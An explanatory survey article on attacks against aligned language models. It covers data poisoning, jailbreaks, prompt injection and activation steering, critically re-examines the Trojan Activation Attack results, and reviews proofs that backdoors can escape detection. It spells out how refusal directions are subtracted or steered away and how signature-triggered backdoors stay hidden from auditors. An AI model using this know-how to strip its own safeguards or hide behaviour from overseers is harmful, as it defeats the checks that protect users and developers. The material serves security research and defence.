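# Detectability, transferability and computational cost of attacks on aligned language models

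## The three kinds of attack and how they are compared

A large language model is a program that continues text. It computes a probability for every token, or fragment of text, that could come next, then picks one and repeats. An aligned model is a language model that its developers have trained further to be helpful and truthful and to refuse harmful requests. An attack is an attempt to undo that training, to get around it, or to make the model harm the people who rely on it.

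Attackers can target a language model in three ways: through its training data, through the text it reads in use, or through its internal values, such as activations. In *Trojan Activation Attack* (2023), Haoran Wang and Kai Shu presented an attack on activations and argued that it was stealthier, more general and required less computation than attacks through data or prompts. Nobody can check these claims without defining each term, and researchers have used all three loosely.

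### Training, weights and activations

Developers build an aligned model in stages. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, illustrates these stages with OpenAI's InstructGPT. In pre-training, an optimisation procedure adjusts the model a little at a time so that it gets better at predicting the next token in a huge quantity of raw internet text. The developers then fine-tune it on a much smaller set of good answers written by people. Finally, people compare pairs of answers, the developers fit a separate "reward model" to those comparisons, and reinforcement learning trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Refusals come mostly from these later stages, which discourage the model from using some of what it learned in pre-training but don't necessarily remove it, so an attacker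 may be able to recover it.

What training adjusts is a very long list of numbers, the weights. Once training ends they stay fixed, the same for every user and every request. Activations are the numbers that the model computes afresh for each input. Every token becomes a list of numbers (a vector) that passes up through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to it, depending on the layer's weights and on the tokens that came before:

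activation after the layer = activation before it + what the layer computes

A model has far more weights than it has numbers in its activation vector. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) estimates the number of weights in a standard model as about 12 × layers × width², where the width is the length of the activation vector. A model with 32 layers and a width of 4,096 therefore has about 6.4 billion weights, while each layer passes 4,096 numbers per token to the next. An attacker who can reach the activations therefore has far fewer numbers to change than one who edits the weights.

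### Where each attack enters

Data poisoning happens before or during training. The attacker puts harmful examples where a developer will collect them, and the developer unknowingly trains on them. The examples can enter at any stage of training, through scraped web pages, example answers or the human comparisons used to train the reward model. The aim is often a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. The trigger may be a particular word, but *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) also describes triggers based on sentence structure or some other property of the text, so there is no fixed string to search for.

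Prompt attacks target a model that is already running. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026), a catalogue of such attacks, defines them as attacks through the input interface that require no access to the training pipeline or the weights. In a jailbreak, the user writes a prompt to get something the model would normally refuse. In a prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in a web page, email or file that the model reads on the user's behalf. Vassilev and colleagues explain that injection works because the model receives instructions and data through one channel and has no separate marking for text it should read but not follow. Researchers use these terms differently. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, treat jailbreaking as a possible subclass or goal of prompt injection, and many authors call a user's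 own override of the system's instructions "direct" injection.

Internal manipulation skips both the data and the prompt. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, call it model tampering and define it as modifying the model's activations or its weights. The simplest version adds a steering vector *v*, scaled by some strength *a*, to the activation *h* at one or more layers while the model runs:

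*h*′ = *h* + *a* × *v*

Directional ablation removes something instead. Suppose that *r* is a refusal direction, a vector of length one along which the requests that a model refuses differ from those it answers. The attacker subtracts whatever part of the activation lies along it:

*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *r*) × *r*

An attacker can also build that subtraction into the weights, after which the altered model needs no special software to run.

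Poisoning and internal manipulation overlap, because training also changes weights. It is useful to separate them by who does the training. Fendley and colleagues reserve "data poisoning" for cases where the victim trains the model with their own procedure, and use "model poisoning" where the attacker controls the training and hands over the finished model. Someone who downloads a model and fine-tunes it on harmful examples hasn't poisoned anybody else's data. Che and colleagues count that as tampering, while *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) groups harmful fine-tuning with poisoning, since both happen at training time. Che's grouping is better for comparing attackers, because the owner of a private copy has no developer to evade. For that reason, *TamperBench* (2026), a test suite for tampering, runs several methods from the poisoning literature with only harmful data. Fine-tuning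 services are harder to classify. The customer uploads the examples and the provider does the training, yet Vassilev and colleagues list the service under control of the model.

Backdoors also span more than one kind of attack. *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (2026) studies a procedure in which one language model receives another's weights and a written instruction, then returns an edited version of the weights. The procedure uses no poisoned data.

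### Access, and who is attacked

Vassilev and colleagues distinguish four attacker capabilities: controlling some training data, sending queries, controlling resources the model will read, and controlling the model itself. These correspond fairly well to the families of attack.

| Attack | Access needed | Usual attacker | Who is attacked | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Some of the training data | Outsider in the data supply | The developer, then the developer's users | Until later training removes it |
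| Jailbreak | Sending prompts | The user | The provider, whose rules the user evades | One conversation |
| Prompt injection | A page, email or file that the model will read | A third party | The user | One session, or longer if the system stores the text |
| Changing activations | The software that runs the model | Owner of a copy, or an intruder | The developer's safeguards, or the users of a hijacked service | While the altered software runs |
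| Changing weights | The weight file | Owner of a copy, a distributor or an intruder | The developer's safeguards, or whoever downloads the file | For the life of that copy |

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) makes the same distinction by duration, classifying jailbreaks and injections as transient and poisoning as persistent.

Preparing an attack can require different access from carrying it out. *SoK*, a survey of jailbreaks (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), describes "white-box" attackers, who use the target's weights to search for an effective prompt. Anyone can then type that prompt into an ordinary chat window. "Black-box" attackers see only the target's replies, though they may first test their attacks on a surrogate, another model that they control.

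An attacker who uses internal manipulation must reach the model's internals each time the attack runs, or have altered the weights beforehand. This is trivial if the weights are openly published, but a hosted model requires a breach or an insider. *TensorCommitments* (2026), which proposes a way for customers to verify that a remote model ran as promised, lists compromised servers, malicious fine-tuning and code injected into the software that runs the model as possible routes, and Che and colleagues add leaked weights.

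Stealth is an achievement only when someone is looking for an attack, such as a provider whose servers an intruder has entered or a company about to install a model that a stranger uploaded. A person who steers a private copy of an open model faces no monitor, so the attack trivially goes undetected.

### Success and detection

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce the behaviour the attacker wants. Xu and colleagues define this formally for jailbreaks. The attacker transforms a harmful request *P*, which the model would refuse, into a new prompt *T*(*P*). The model replies with *R*, and a judge, usually another language model, decides whether *R* fulfils *P*. The judge sees the original request because the disguised one may no longer show what the attacker wanted. For a backdoor, researchers count successes on inputs that contain the trigger and separately check that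 the model still performs normally without it.

How informative an attack success rate is depends on the conditions under which it was measured. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two models that receive the same request. One complies at once, while the other resists nine attempts before complying on the tenth. With a budget of ten attempts, the success rate is 100% for both.

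A detector gives each case a suspicion score and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold chosen by its operator. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more innocent cases, so a detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate. Evaluators therefore usually fix the false-alarm rate first, at 1% for instance, and report the share of attacks detected at the corresponding threshold. Even at 1%, false alarms can far outnumber real ones. If a service receives a million harmless requests and a hundred attacks a day, a detector that catches ninety of the attacks will also flag 10,000 harmless requests, and fewer than one alarm in a hundred will be real. A case may be a training document, a prompt or an entire model, and detection rates for different kinds of case aren't comparable.

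A defender can look in five places.

- In the data, developers can filter suspicious examples, trace where documents came from, and check downloads against published cryptographic hashes.
- In the prompt, a filter can screen text before the model reads it.
- In the weights, a recipient can compare a file with the publisher's signed original, or search it for signs of a backdoor when no clean original exists.
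- In the activations, a monitor can watch the model's internal state as it runs.
- In the output, a filter can inspect the answer before it reaches anyone.

Few defenders can inspect all five of the training data, weights, prompt, activations and output. Xu and colleagues separate black-box defenders, who see only inputs and outputs, from white-box defenders, who can also monitor the model's internals. Each attack leaves traces in different places. Poisoned examples are in the training data, and after training their effect is in the weights, but the prompt contains at most a trigger. A jailbreak is visible in the prompt and doesn't change the weights. A steering vector leaves the data, prompt and stored weights unchanged, but it alters the activations and, if it works, the output. Internal attacks may therefore be stealthy against a defender with a prompt filter but not against one who monitors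 activations.

Fendley and colleagues found that researchers have used "stealthiness" loosely, to mean good performance on clean inputs, a small share of poisoned data, or poisoned examples with correct labels. None of these properties measures how often a detector would catch the attack. Fendley and colleagues separate input stealthiness (how well poisoned data escapes notice) from model stealthiness (how well the resulting model performs).

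### Four senses of transfer

An attack transfers if it succeeds somewhere other than where the attacker built it. There are four kinds of transfer, and an attack may achieve one but not the others.

Transfer to new requests means that an attack built on some harmful questions also works on others. Vassilev and colleagues call such attacks universal. A phrase that gets a model to answer most forbidden questions is more useful to an attacker than one that works on a single question.

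Transfer to other tasks is a larger step because the attack has to produce a different kind of behaviour. An attack that makes a model answer dangerous questions might or might not also make it state falsehoods or write insecure code.

Vassilev and colleagues use "transferable" to mean that an attack transfers to other models. The obvious test is to copy the attack to another model unchanged. A prompt can be copied this way because it is text, which any language model accepts. A steering vector of 4,096 numbers can't be added to activations that are 5,120 long, and even when the lengths match, the same direction may not represent the same thing in both models. The method for computing the vector may still transfer, but the attacker has to apply it again with access to the new model's internals. Both kinds of transfer get called generality, but they should be distinguished because a method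 that works on every model is no use against one whose activations the attacker cannot read.

An attack transfers through later training if it still works after someone trains the model further. For poisoning, this is nearly the only kind of transfer that matters, because developers normally apply safety training after the stage that the attacker contaminated. For a prompt or a steering vector, it means that the attack still works after the model is updated. Fendley and colleagues use "persistence" for both survival through further fine-tuning and success on a different task, so a reader has to check which of the two a given persistence figure measures.

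### Counting the computation

Researchers count computation in floating-point operations, or FLOPs, each a single addition or multiplication; a TFLOP is a trillion of them. Two estimates cover most cases:

running a model ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens

training a model ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

"Parameters" here means the number of weights. Kaplan and colleagues set out both estimates in 2020. Running the model (the forward pass) uses each weight in one multiplication and one addition per token, which gives the 2. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how each weight should change. *CWM* (2025), the technical report on a code-writing model, explains that this pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass because it needs gradients for both the weights and the inputs to each layer. The backward pass therefore adds about 4 operations per weight per token, which brings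 the total for training to about 6.

For a model with 8 billion parameters, processing 1,000 tokens takes about 16 TFLOPs, fine-tuning on a million tokens takes about 48,000 TFLOPs, and pre-training on 15 trillion tokens would take about 720 billion TFLOPs.

These formulas are approximations that omit the computation relating each token to all the earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text. By Kaplan's formula, this computation equals the rest of the forward pass when the text's length in tokens is 12 times the model's width, or about 49,000 tokens at a width of 4,096. For models that activate only some of their weights for each token, only the active weights count. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission, still recommend the simple training formula in most situations. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, it gives 3.8 × 10²⁵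 FLOPs, about 6% below a detailed calculation.

Ehghaghi and colleagues measure attacks in FLOPs, adapting the work factor from classical security, which is the effort an adversary must spend to break a system. FLOPs don't depend on the chip or the software, and they allow very different attacks to be compared on one scale. The total has to cover every model involved, so they include the target, any helper model that writes prompts, and the judge, though an attacker who reads the replies in person wouldn't need a judge model. *Fair ASR* (2026) objects that a single total merges resources that constrain attackers in different ways, and that outsiders generally can't know the FLOPs of a closed model, so it compares attacks by the number of calls to the target. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates the dollars needed to find a reusable jailbreak from the price of a query, how often candidates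 succeed, and how much testing it takes to be sure that one is reliable.

Whatever the unit, a one-off cost and a per-use cost behave differently. If preparation costs *C* and each use costs a further *u*, then over *n* uses the average is:

cost per use = *C* ÷ *n* + *u*

Fine-tuning away a model's refusals takes 48,000 TFLOPs, while a single answer takes 16. Spread over 100,000 answers, the fine-tuning adds less than half a TFLOP to each. If a jailbreak needs a new search for every question, its computation can't be spread this way. An answer takes 16 TFLOPs with or without an attack, so *u* should include only the computation the attack adds, such as processing the extra tokens of a longer prompt.

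Who pays for the computation also matters. In data poisoning, the victim pays for the training run, and the attacker may do little more than write some documents. In a jailbreak of a hosted model, the provider runs the computation and the attacker pays the listed price per token, or nothing on a free account. An attacker who steers a private copy pays for everything, including the hardware to hold the model. FLOP counts also exclude the cost of gaining access, which could easily be the largest expense in a steering attack on somebody else's server.

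## The 2023 experiment behind the claim that internal attacks are lighter

Wang and Shu (2024) argue in *Trojan Activation Attack* that poisoning a large model is too expensive for most attackers because it requires fine-tuning. Hand-written jailbreaks, they say, are easy to notice and don't work universally, and automated searches for malicious prompts are slow and take a lot of memory. In their view, a steering vector is harder to detect, works with any user prompt and against any part of the model's alignment, and takes little compute because it needs no training.

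Wang and Shu's *Trojan Activation Attack* first appeared on 15 November 2023, and a revised version was published at CIKM, a conference on information and knowledge management, in October 2024. Steering was already known. In *Red Teaming Language Models via Activation Engineering*, Rimsky (2023) had proposed subtracting a "refusal" vector from a model's activations to see what the model would then agree to do. Rimsky's purpose was defensive, because a behaviour that steering easily brings out may also appear in ordinary use. Wang and Shu added an automatic way to choose which layer to steer, tests on four kinds of alignment, and an attack scenario.

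### Who attacks whom

The attacker in this scenario downloads an open-weight model, adds the steering vector, and offers the result to the public through a web service, an application or a model-sharing site. The victims are users who type ordinary prompts and get false, abusive or biased answers. Wang and Shu acknowledge that the attacker needs white-box access.

Part of the stealth claim depends on this scenario. Wang and Shu point out that an attacker who alters the prompt would have to hide the change from the user, while one who alters activations has no prompt to hide. That is true when someone tampers with other people's prompts, but in an ordinary jailbreak the user is the attacker and wrote the prompt. Even in their scenario, the advantage is small for a web service, because its operator controls both the activations and the text it adds to prompts, and customers normally see neither.

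One of the experiment's four targets, getting the model to help with crimes, doesn't fit the scenario well, because a user who asks for that help and gets it isn't the victim of the attack. The natural attacker for this target is the owner of a private copy of the model, who has nobody to hide the attack from.

### Making and adding the vector

The method starts from pairs of answers. For each prompt in a set *P*, it needs an aligned answer and a misaligned one. The misaligned answer comes from a "teacher", which is a model without alignment training, such as the base version of Llama 2 when the target is Llama 2 Chat. Where a dataset already contained bad answers, Wang and Shu used those. The attacker records the activations that go with each answer at every layer, then takes the average difference at the chosen layer:

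*z* = (1 ÷ |*P*|) × Σ (*a*⁺ᵢ − *a*⁻ᵢ)

Here |*P*| is the number of prompts, *a*⁺ᵢ is the activation for the aligned answer to prompt *i*, and *a*⁻ᵢ is the activation for the misaligned one. Averaging over many prompts tends to cancel what is specific to each prompt and keep what the pairs have in common.

The notation assigns *a*⁻ to the teacher, which can't be quite right. In the toxicity tests the teacher was Llama 2 13B, whose activation vectors have more dimensions than those of the 7B target, so one can't be subtracted from the other. The equation works if the teacher only generates the bad answer and both sets of activations come from the target model. Wang and Shu describe doing something similar in a preliminary test, where they appended a good and a bad response to each prompt and recorded the activations for both.

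To choose the layer, they look for the place where the two sets of activations differ most, as measured by the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

*D*(*a*⁺, *a*⁻) = ½ KL(*a*⁺ ‖ *m*) + ½ KL(*a*⁻ ‖ *m*), where *m* = (*a*⁺ + *a*⁻) ÷ 2

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Its value depends on which distribution comes first. The Jensen-Shannon version avoids this by comparing each distribution with the average of the two, and it is zero only when they are identical. The formula applies to probabilities, but activations can be negative, so they have to be converted first, and the definition doesn't specify how.

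Wang and Shu searched only the middle layers, because earlier research had found that the first layers of a language model mostly handle grammar and later ones handle meaning. They also plotted activations from Llama 2 7B for refusals and compliant answers. The two were mixed together at layer 7 but formed separate clusters at layer 10.

The last step is the usual steering equation, with *x* as the activation and *c* as the strength, applied at the chosen layer to every prompt:

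*x*′ = *x* + *c* × *z*

Since *z* points from misaligned answers towards aligned ones, *c* must be negative for the attack to work. Wang and Shu's analysis fits this, because the model's activations at words such as "cannot" had a positive dot product with the vector, meaning that they pointed partly the same way. If, for example, activations had only two numbers, averaging (3, 1) for aligned answers and (1, 1) for misaligned ones, *z* would be (2, 0). With *c* = −1, the attack would then change an activation of (2.5, 4) to (0.5, 4), altering only the number whose average differs between aligned and misaligned answers.

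If *c* is too small, the attack has no effect, and if it is too large, the text stops making sense. Wang and Shu set limits for *c* by hand and tried values within that range, scoring each on how well the attack worked and on perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model. They say they have no theoretical argument for the best value.

### Results on four benchmarks

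The main targets were the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 Chat, Meta's open-weight chat model, and Vicuna 1.5, a chat model that other researchers built on Llama 2. Wang and Shu used two prompt formats: "freeform", which is a direct request, and "choice", in which the model picks between an aligned and a misaligned answer, labelled A and B. The freeform results are more informative because a model can pick the misaligned answer without writing anything harmful.

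The experiment tested truthfulness with TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. The score was the share of answers that two judge models rated both true and informative. On Llama 2 with freeform prompts, it fell from 65.48% to 55.32%. The average drop across both models and both formats was noticeable but moderate, at 10.68 percentage points.

The effect on toxicity looks much larger. In the freeform test, Llama 2 refused 97.29% of 700 ToxiGen prompts about minority groups before the attack and 17.00% after it, while the share of toxic answers rose from 2.71% to 83.00%. The two rates add up to exactly 100% both before and after the attack, so the classifier must have labelled every answer that wasn't a refusal as toxic. The toxicity score therefore provides no information beyond the refusal rate.

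To measure bias, Wang and Shu asked the models to continue sentences from Wikipedia and scored the sentiment from −1 to 1. Llama 2's average fell from 0.669 to 0.232 with freeform prompts but barely changed with choice prompts, and Vicuna's rose with choice prompts. Bias is a difference between groups, so a lower average doesn't demonstrate it, as they acknowledge. The gap between Llama 2's scores for American actors and actresses widened from 0.035 to 0.093 after the attack, but both scores fell by more than 0.5, so most of the change was a general shift toward negative sentiment.

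The harmful requests came from AdvBench, a dataset of instructions such as writing malware or spreading hate. The experiment measured how often the model used a known refusal phrase. For *BackdoorLLM*, a benchmark of backdoor attacks, Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) later ran the same attack using the published code. They report success rates, so the refusal rates in the table are 100% minus those figures.

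| Model and prompt format | Wang and Shu: before | After | Li and colleagues: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, freeform | 75.58% | 48.27% | 75.58% | 48.85% |
| Llama 2 7B, choice | 75.96% | 23.08% | 75.96% | 32.50% |
| Vicuna 7B, freeform | 81.92% | 1.73% | 80.77% | 29.81% |
| Vicuna 7B, choice | 95.58% | 54.42% | 94.81% | 28.08% |

The second run reproduced the Llama 2 freeform result almost exactly, but Vicuna still refused about 30% of requests, compared with 1.73% in the original paper, which was that paper's most striking result. With choice prompts, the attack worked better on Vicuna in the second run than Wang and Shu had reported. One possible explanation is the strength *c*, which both teams tuned by search.

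A drop in refusals can overstate the rise in useful harmful answers. Wang and Shu acknowledge that when they asked a steered model for code to write spam emails, it complied but the result was poor. They suspect that the steering vector damages the model's usefulness in general. They didn't measure how often the model complied with a poor answer. The gap can be large, at least for prompt attacks. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) reports a success rate of 68.7% against a small Llama model on AdvBench when the test only checked how the reply began, and 39.9% when GPT-4o judged the reply.

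### The comparison with GCG

GCG is the only other attack whose results are reported alongside these. It uses the target's gradients to search for a string of tokens to append to a request. Wang and Shu took its success rates, 84% on Llama 2 and 98% on Vicuna, from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) and converted them into refusal rates of 16% and 2%. The refusal rates with steering were 48.27% on Llama 2 and 1.73% on Vicuna. GCG was therefore far more effective on Llama 2 and about equally effective on Vicuna, or well ahead on both if the second run is a better guide.

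The two sets of figures aren't directly comparable. Zou and colleagues counted a success when the model made a reasonable attempt at the task, which is stricter than Wang and Shu's test, the absence of a refusal phrase. They also tested their string on 100 requests they hadn't used to build it. Wang and Shu average over all the prompts in a dataset to get the vector, and they don't report setting any aside for testing. Their percentages fit the full 520 requests in AdvBench (1.73% is 9 out of 520), so they probably tested on the same requests they used to build the vector. Steering still did worse on Llama 2, even though both differences favour it.

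### Stealth without a detector

Wang and Shu ran no detector on their attack, nor on a poisoned model or a malicious prompt for comparison. They report no detection or false-alarm rates. Their claim of stealth rests only on the argument that existing defences inspect prompts, which this attack doesn't change. The argument is correct but incomplete, because a filter on the output would still check the abusive answer.

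An ordinary safety test would also expose the attack. Li and colleagues, who cite the paper under an earlier title, *Backdoor Activation Attack*, class the attack as a backdoor, but it has no chosen trigger, and the vector acts on every prompt. Anyone who ran AdvBench on the steered Vicuna would find that it refused 30% or fewer of the harmful requests, whereas the original model is known to refuse about 80%. Poisoning is stealthier by this measure, because a model with a backdoor from poisoned data can pass the test. When Li and colleagues poisoned Llama 2 13B using five different methods, it complied with an average of about 10% of harmful requests without the trigger, the same as the clean model, and about 90% with it.

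The simpler of the two countermeasures Wang and Shu suggest is to check that a deployed model is clean and contains no additional files, because the attacker has to store the vector somewhere and load it. A recipient could therefore expose the attack as they describe it without analysing any activations. The check would fail against an operator who controls the server and lets nobody inspect it. It is also less useful to people who deliberately install steering vectors to adjust a model's behaviour, as some now do. *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* shows that an attacker can poison the data used to create such a vector so that it also weakens refusals.

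The other countermeasure is a mechanism inside the model that would make its output meaningless whenever a vector is added. Wang and Shu offer no design for this mechanism and didn't test the idea.

### A general method, but a separate vector for each target

Once the vector is in place, it acts on every request, so the attacker doesn't have to craft anything for a new question. The experiment probably didn't test how well the attack works on questions that weren't used to build the vector. Li and colleagues describe building the vector from 400 AdvBench requests and testing it on the other 120, but their figures may not come from unseen requests either. Several of their percentages can't be shares of 120 but do fit the full 520. For example, they report 70.19%, while 84 out of 120 is 70.00% and 85 is 70.83%.

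Wang and Shu used the same method for each task, but computed separate vectors for truthfulness, toxicity, bias and harmfulness from separate datasets. They didn't report using the toxicity vector to make a model lie, or the truthfulness vector to make it answer harmful requests. Each target model also needed its own vector, layer and strength. Li and colleagues found no single strength that was best across models or tasks. By contrast, Zou and colleagues used GCG strings built on open models to attack closed ones.

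The attack's success depended even on how the prompt was worded. On the toxicity prompts, steering cut Vicuna's refusal rate from 62.71% to 2.71% in the freeform format but only from 86.14% to 77.86% in the choice format. This makes it hard to argue that the attack works regardless of the input.

The evidence on larger models is mixed. Wang and Shu tested Llama 2 at three sizes on truthfulness with freeform prompts and found similar drops: 10.16 points at 7B, 11.03 at 13B and 9.98 at 70B. That supports their claim that the attack scales, though only for truthfulness. On harmful requests, Li and colleagues found that steering Llama 2 13B raised the success rate from 25.19% to 98.46% with choice prompts, but with freeform prompts the rate fell from 28.27% to 25.38%. They conclude that the attack is ineffective on more capable models, but only the freeform result supports this.

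### Two sets of timings

Adding a vector of 4,096 numbers takes 4,096 additions per token, while running a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 14 billion operations per token. The vector therefore adds less than a millionth to the computation, so the claim of "little or no overhead" is fair once the vector exists.

The one-off computing time is unclear because Wang and Shu give two incompatible sets of figures for it. Their table lists 4 minutes 25 seconds to generate a freeform vector for the 7B model and 1 hour 44 minutes 46 seconds for the 70B model. The text puts the same steps at about 1 hour 30 minutes and 74 hours 51 minutes. Both the 2023 preprint and the published paper contain this discrepancy.

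The text's figure is about 20 times the table's for the small model and 43 times for the large one, so a mistake over units can't explain both gaps. As a rough check, a model ten times larger should need about ten times the computation for the same prompts, but the 70B model took 24 times as long as the 7B model by the table and 50 times as long by the text. Memory limits and communication between chips could account for some of the excess. The table's ratio is closer to what one would expect, but that isn't strong evidence that the table is right. Wang and Shu measured the table's times on a cluster of eight A6000 graphics processors. If the text's times came from the same cluster, a vector for the 70B model took 14 processor-hours by the table or about 600 by the text.

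The choice matters for the comparison with prompt attacks. Wang and Shu say GCG takes about three hours to find a suffix that works on a single prompt, without naming the model or the hardware. Steering a 7B model is either forty times faster than that or twice as fast. But the success rates they quote for GCG, 16% and 2%, come from a reusable suffix that Zou and colleagues built on 25 requests and then applied to 100 others. Wang and Shu therefore pair the success rate of a reusable suffix with the time needed to find a single-prompt one. A reusable suffix should take longer to find, since it has to work on many requests, but the attacker only has to find it once, as with a steering vector. GCG also uses more memory because it has to store gradients, which is a disadvantage with either kind of suffix.

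The timings also cover only generating the vector. To find a good strength, the attacker must generate and score a batch of answers at each value, and repeat this for each model, target and prompt format. Li and colleagues found this search demanding enough to limit the attack's practical use. They rated steering as low in practicality and data poisoning as high, though they didn't publish timings for either.

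Li and colleagues implanted backdoors in 7B and 13B models with a few hundred examples and LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest fixed. This weakens the premise that poor attackers can't afford fine-tuning. Wang and Shu cite the expense of fine-tuning as a reason to prefer steering, but they give no measured cost for a poisoning attack.

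## What can be proved about detecting each kind of attack

Wang and Shu called steering stealthy without running a detector. Testing several would have shown only whether those detectors caught it, whereas a proof can cover every possible detector, including ones not yet invented, if its assumptions hold. Cryptographers have proved that certain backdoors and malicious prompts escape all efficient detectors. For steering, the theory identifies the best possible detector and predicts how often it succeeds.

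### Backdoors that escape every efficient test

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key that lets it alter any application very slightly so that the model approves it. The paper examines whether the bank could detect this backdoor.

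Their definition compares an honest training procedure with one that produces a backdoored model and a key. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell noticeably better than by guessing which procedure produced a given model. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size (polynomial time), which excludes searching through every possible key. A backdoor is undetectable from outputs ("black-box" undetectable) if the bank can't find it by testing the model on inputs of its choice, and undetectable from weights ("white-box" undetectable) if the bank can't find it even by reading every weight and all the training data.

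To hide a backdoor from output tests, Goldwasser and colleagues use digital signatures. The owner of a signature scheme has a secret key that signs messages and a public key with which anyone can check a signature but nobody can produce one. The backdoored model treats one part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature:

- if the signature is valid for the message, the model gives the answer that the attacker chose;
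- otherwise, it gives the original model's answer.

To trigger the backdoor, the attacker signs the message and writes the signature into digits that hardly matter, such as the last digits of the loan amount. An ordinary input almost never contains a valid signature by chance. If the bank found an input on which the backdoored and original models disagreed, that input would contain a valid signature, so the bank would have forged one without the secret key. Cryptographers assume that this is infeasible, so no feasible amount of testing would reveal the backdoor. The attack works for any classifier and assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

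An auditor who inspects the weights can still find the backdoor, because the signature check is an extra circuit beside the original network and Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide it. An auditor who recognised the circuit could remove it, or use the public key to block every triggered input. But more training might not remove it. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can make any network immune to gradient descent, the standard training method, by running three copies and taking a majority vote. A small change to any single weight never changes the vote, so gradient descent makes no adjustments.

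Hiding a backdoor from someone who reads the weights is much harder. Goldwasser and colleagues manage it for random Fourier features, a simple kind of classifier that computes

output = sign of Σ *w*ᵢ × cos(2π(*g*ᵢ · *x* + *b*ᵢ))

The honest procedure draws each vector *g*ᵢ at random from a bell curve and never trains it. Training adjusts only the weights *w*ᵢ. The attacker draws the *g*ᵢ from a slightly different distribution, built around a secret vector *k* so that *g*ᵢ · *k* is nearly always close to a whole number plus a half. Adding *k* to the input then shifts every cosine by half a cycle, which reverses its sign:

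cos(2π(*t* + ½)) = −cos(2π*t*)

Reversing every term reverses the decision. Anyone who could tell these *g*ᵢ from honestly generated ones could also solve "continuous learning with errors", a problem at least as hard as the lattice problems that much quantum-resistant encryption depends on. The attacker tampers only with the random numbers, so the bank could supply the data, check every step of the training and still receive a backdoored model. In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) built the backdoor with ordinary numerical software, and their statistical tests found no sign of it.

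### How far the backdoor proofs reach

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a backdoor can be undetectable from the weights only for random Fourier features and for networks with a single hidden layer of random weights, whereas language models have dozens of layers, all trained. The Fourier backdoor may also give the key holder little advantage. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out that an outsider without the key can efficiently find input alterations that work better than the backdoor's.

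More recent proofs cover deeper networks, with other restrictions. Bogdanov and colleagues require a random first layer that training never changes, and later layers that neither stretch nor shrink distances too much. Their backdoor also has a different effect, making very different inputs produce nearly the same output. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, study ordinary pre-trained image classifiers, but prove only that the backdoored model is indistinguishable from a copy of the original with random noise added to its weights. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, object that training would not naturally produce such a noisy copy. The objection is serious because an auditor wants to know whether a model differs from normally trained ones. Eggen and colleagues only conjecture that their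 own backdoor is undetectable.

Two constructions do apply to language models. The first uses program obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that nobody can work out how it operates. Bogdanov and colleagues consider it far from practical, and it hides the backdoor only among models that already contain obfuscated circuits. Eggen and colleagues describe the second as preventing an efficient auditor from finding an input that triggers the backdoor, but not fully hiding that the backdoor exists.

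In all these cases, the attacker controls the weights or the random numbers used in training, not just some of the data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that this difference matters. Suppose the attacker's secret rule for what counts as a trigger reaches the model only through labels that mark each training example as triggered or not. If the backdoor works, the training procedure has learned the rule from those examples, so a defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn it too. If the rule is too hard to learn, the model can't learn it either and there is no backdoor. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction of the rule rose together when the rule was easy, and both stayed at chance when it was cryptographically hard.

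The defender in Kaneko's theorem needs examples that set off the backdoor, which a company that doesn't suspect one won't have. The theorem is also about reconstructing the trigger rule, so it doesn't settle whether a defender can tell that a poisoned model has a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues expected that poisoning would probably not be undetectable in their sense, because statistical methods had already picked out poisoned examples. The strongest proofs that an attack can stay hidden therefore apply to attackers who build or edit the model. Experiments are needed to measure how often defenders catch attackers who can only contribute data.

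### Why a fast filter can't catch every harmful prompt

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, study filters that check each prompt before the model reads it. They assume that the filter runs much faster than the model and cannot access the model's internals while in use. If the filter were as powerful as the model, the operator could use the filter in the model's place, but would then have to align the filter.

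Under these conditions, they prove that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a language model and a source of malicious prompts such that no fast filter can tell the malicious prompts from the innocent ones.

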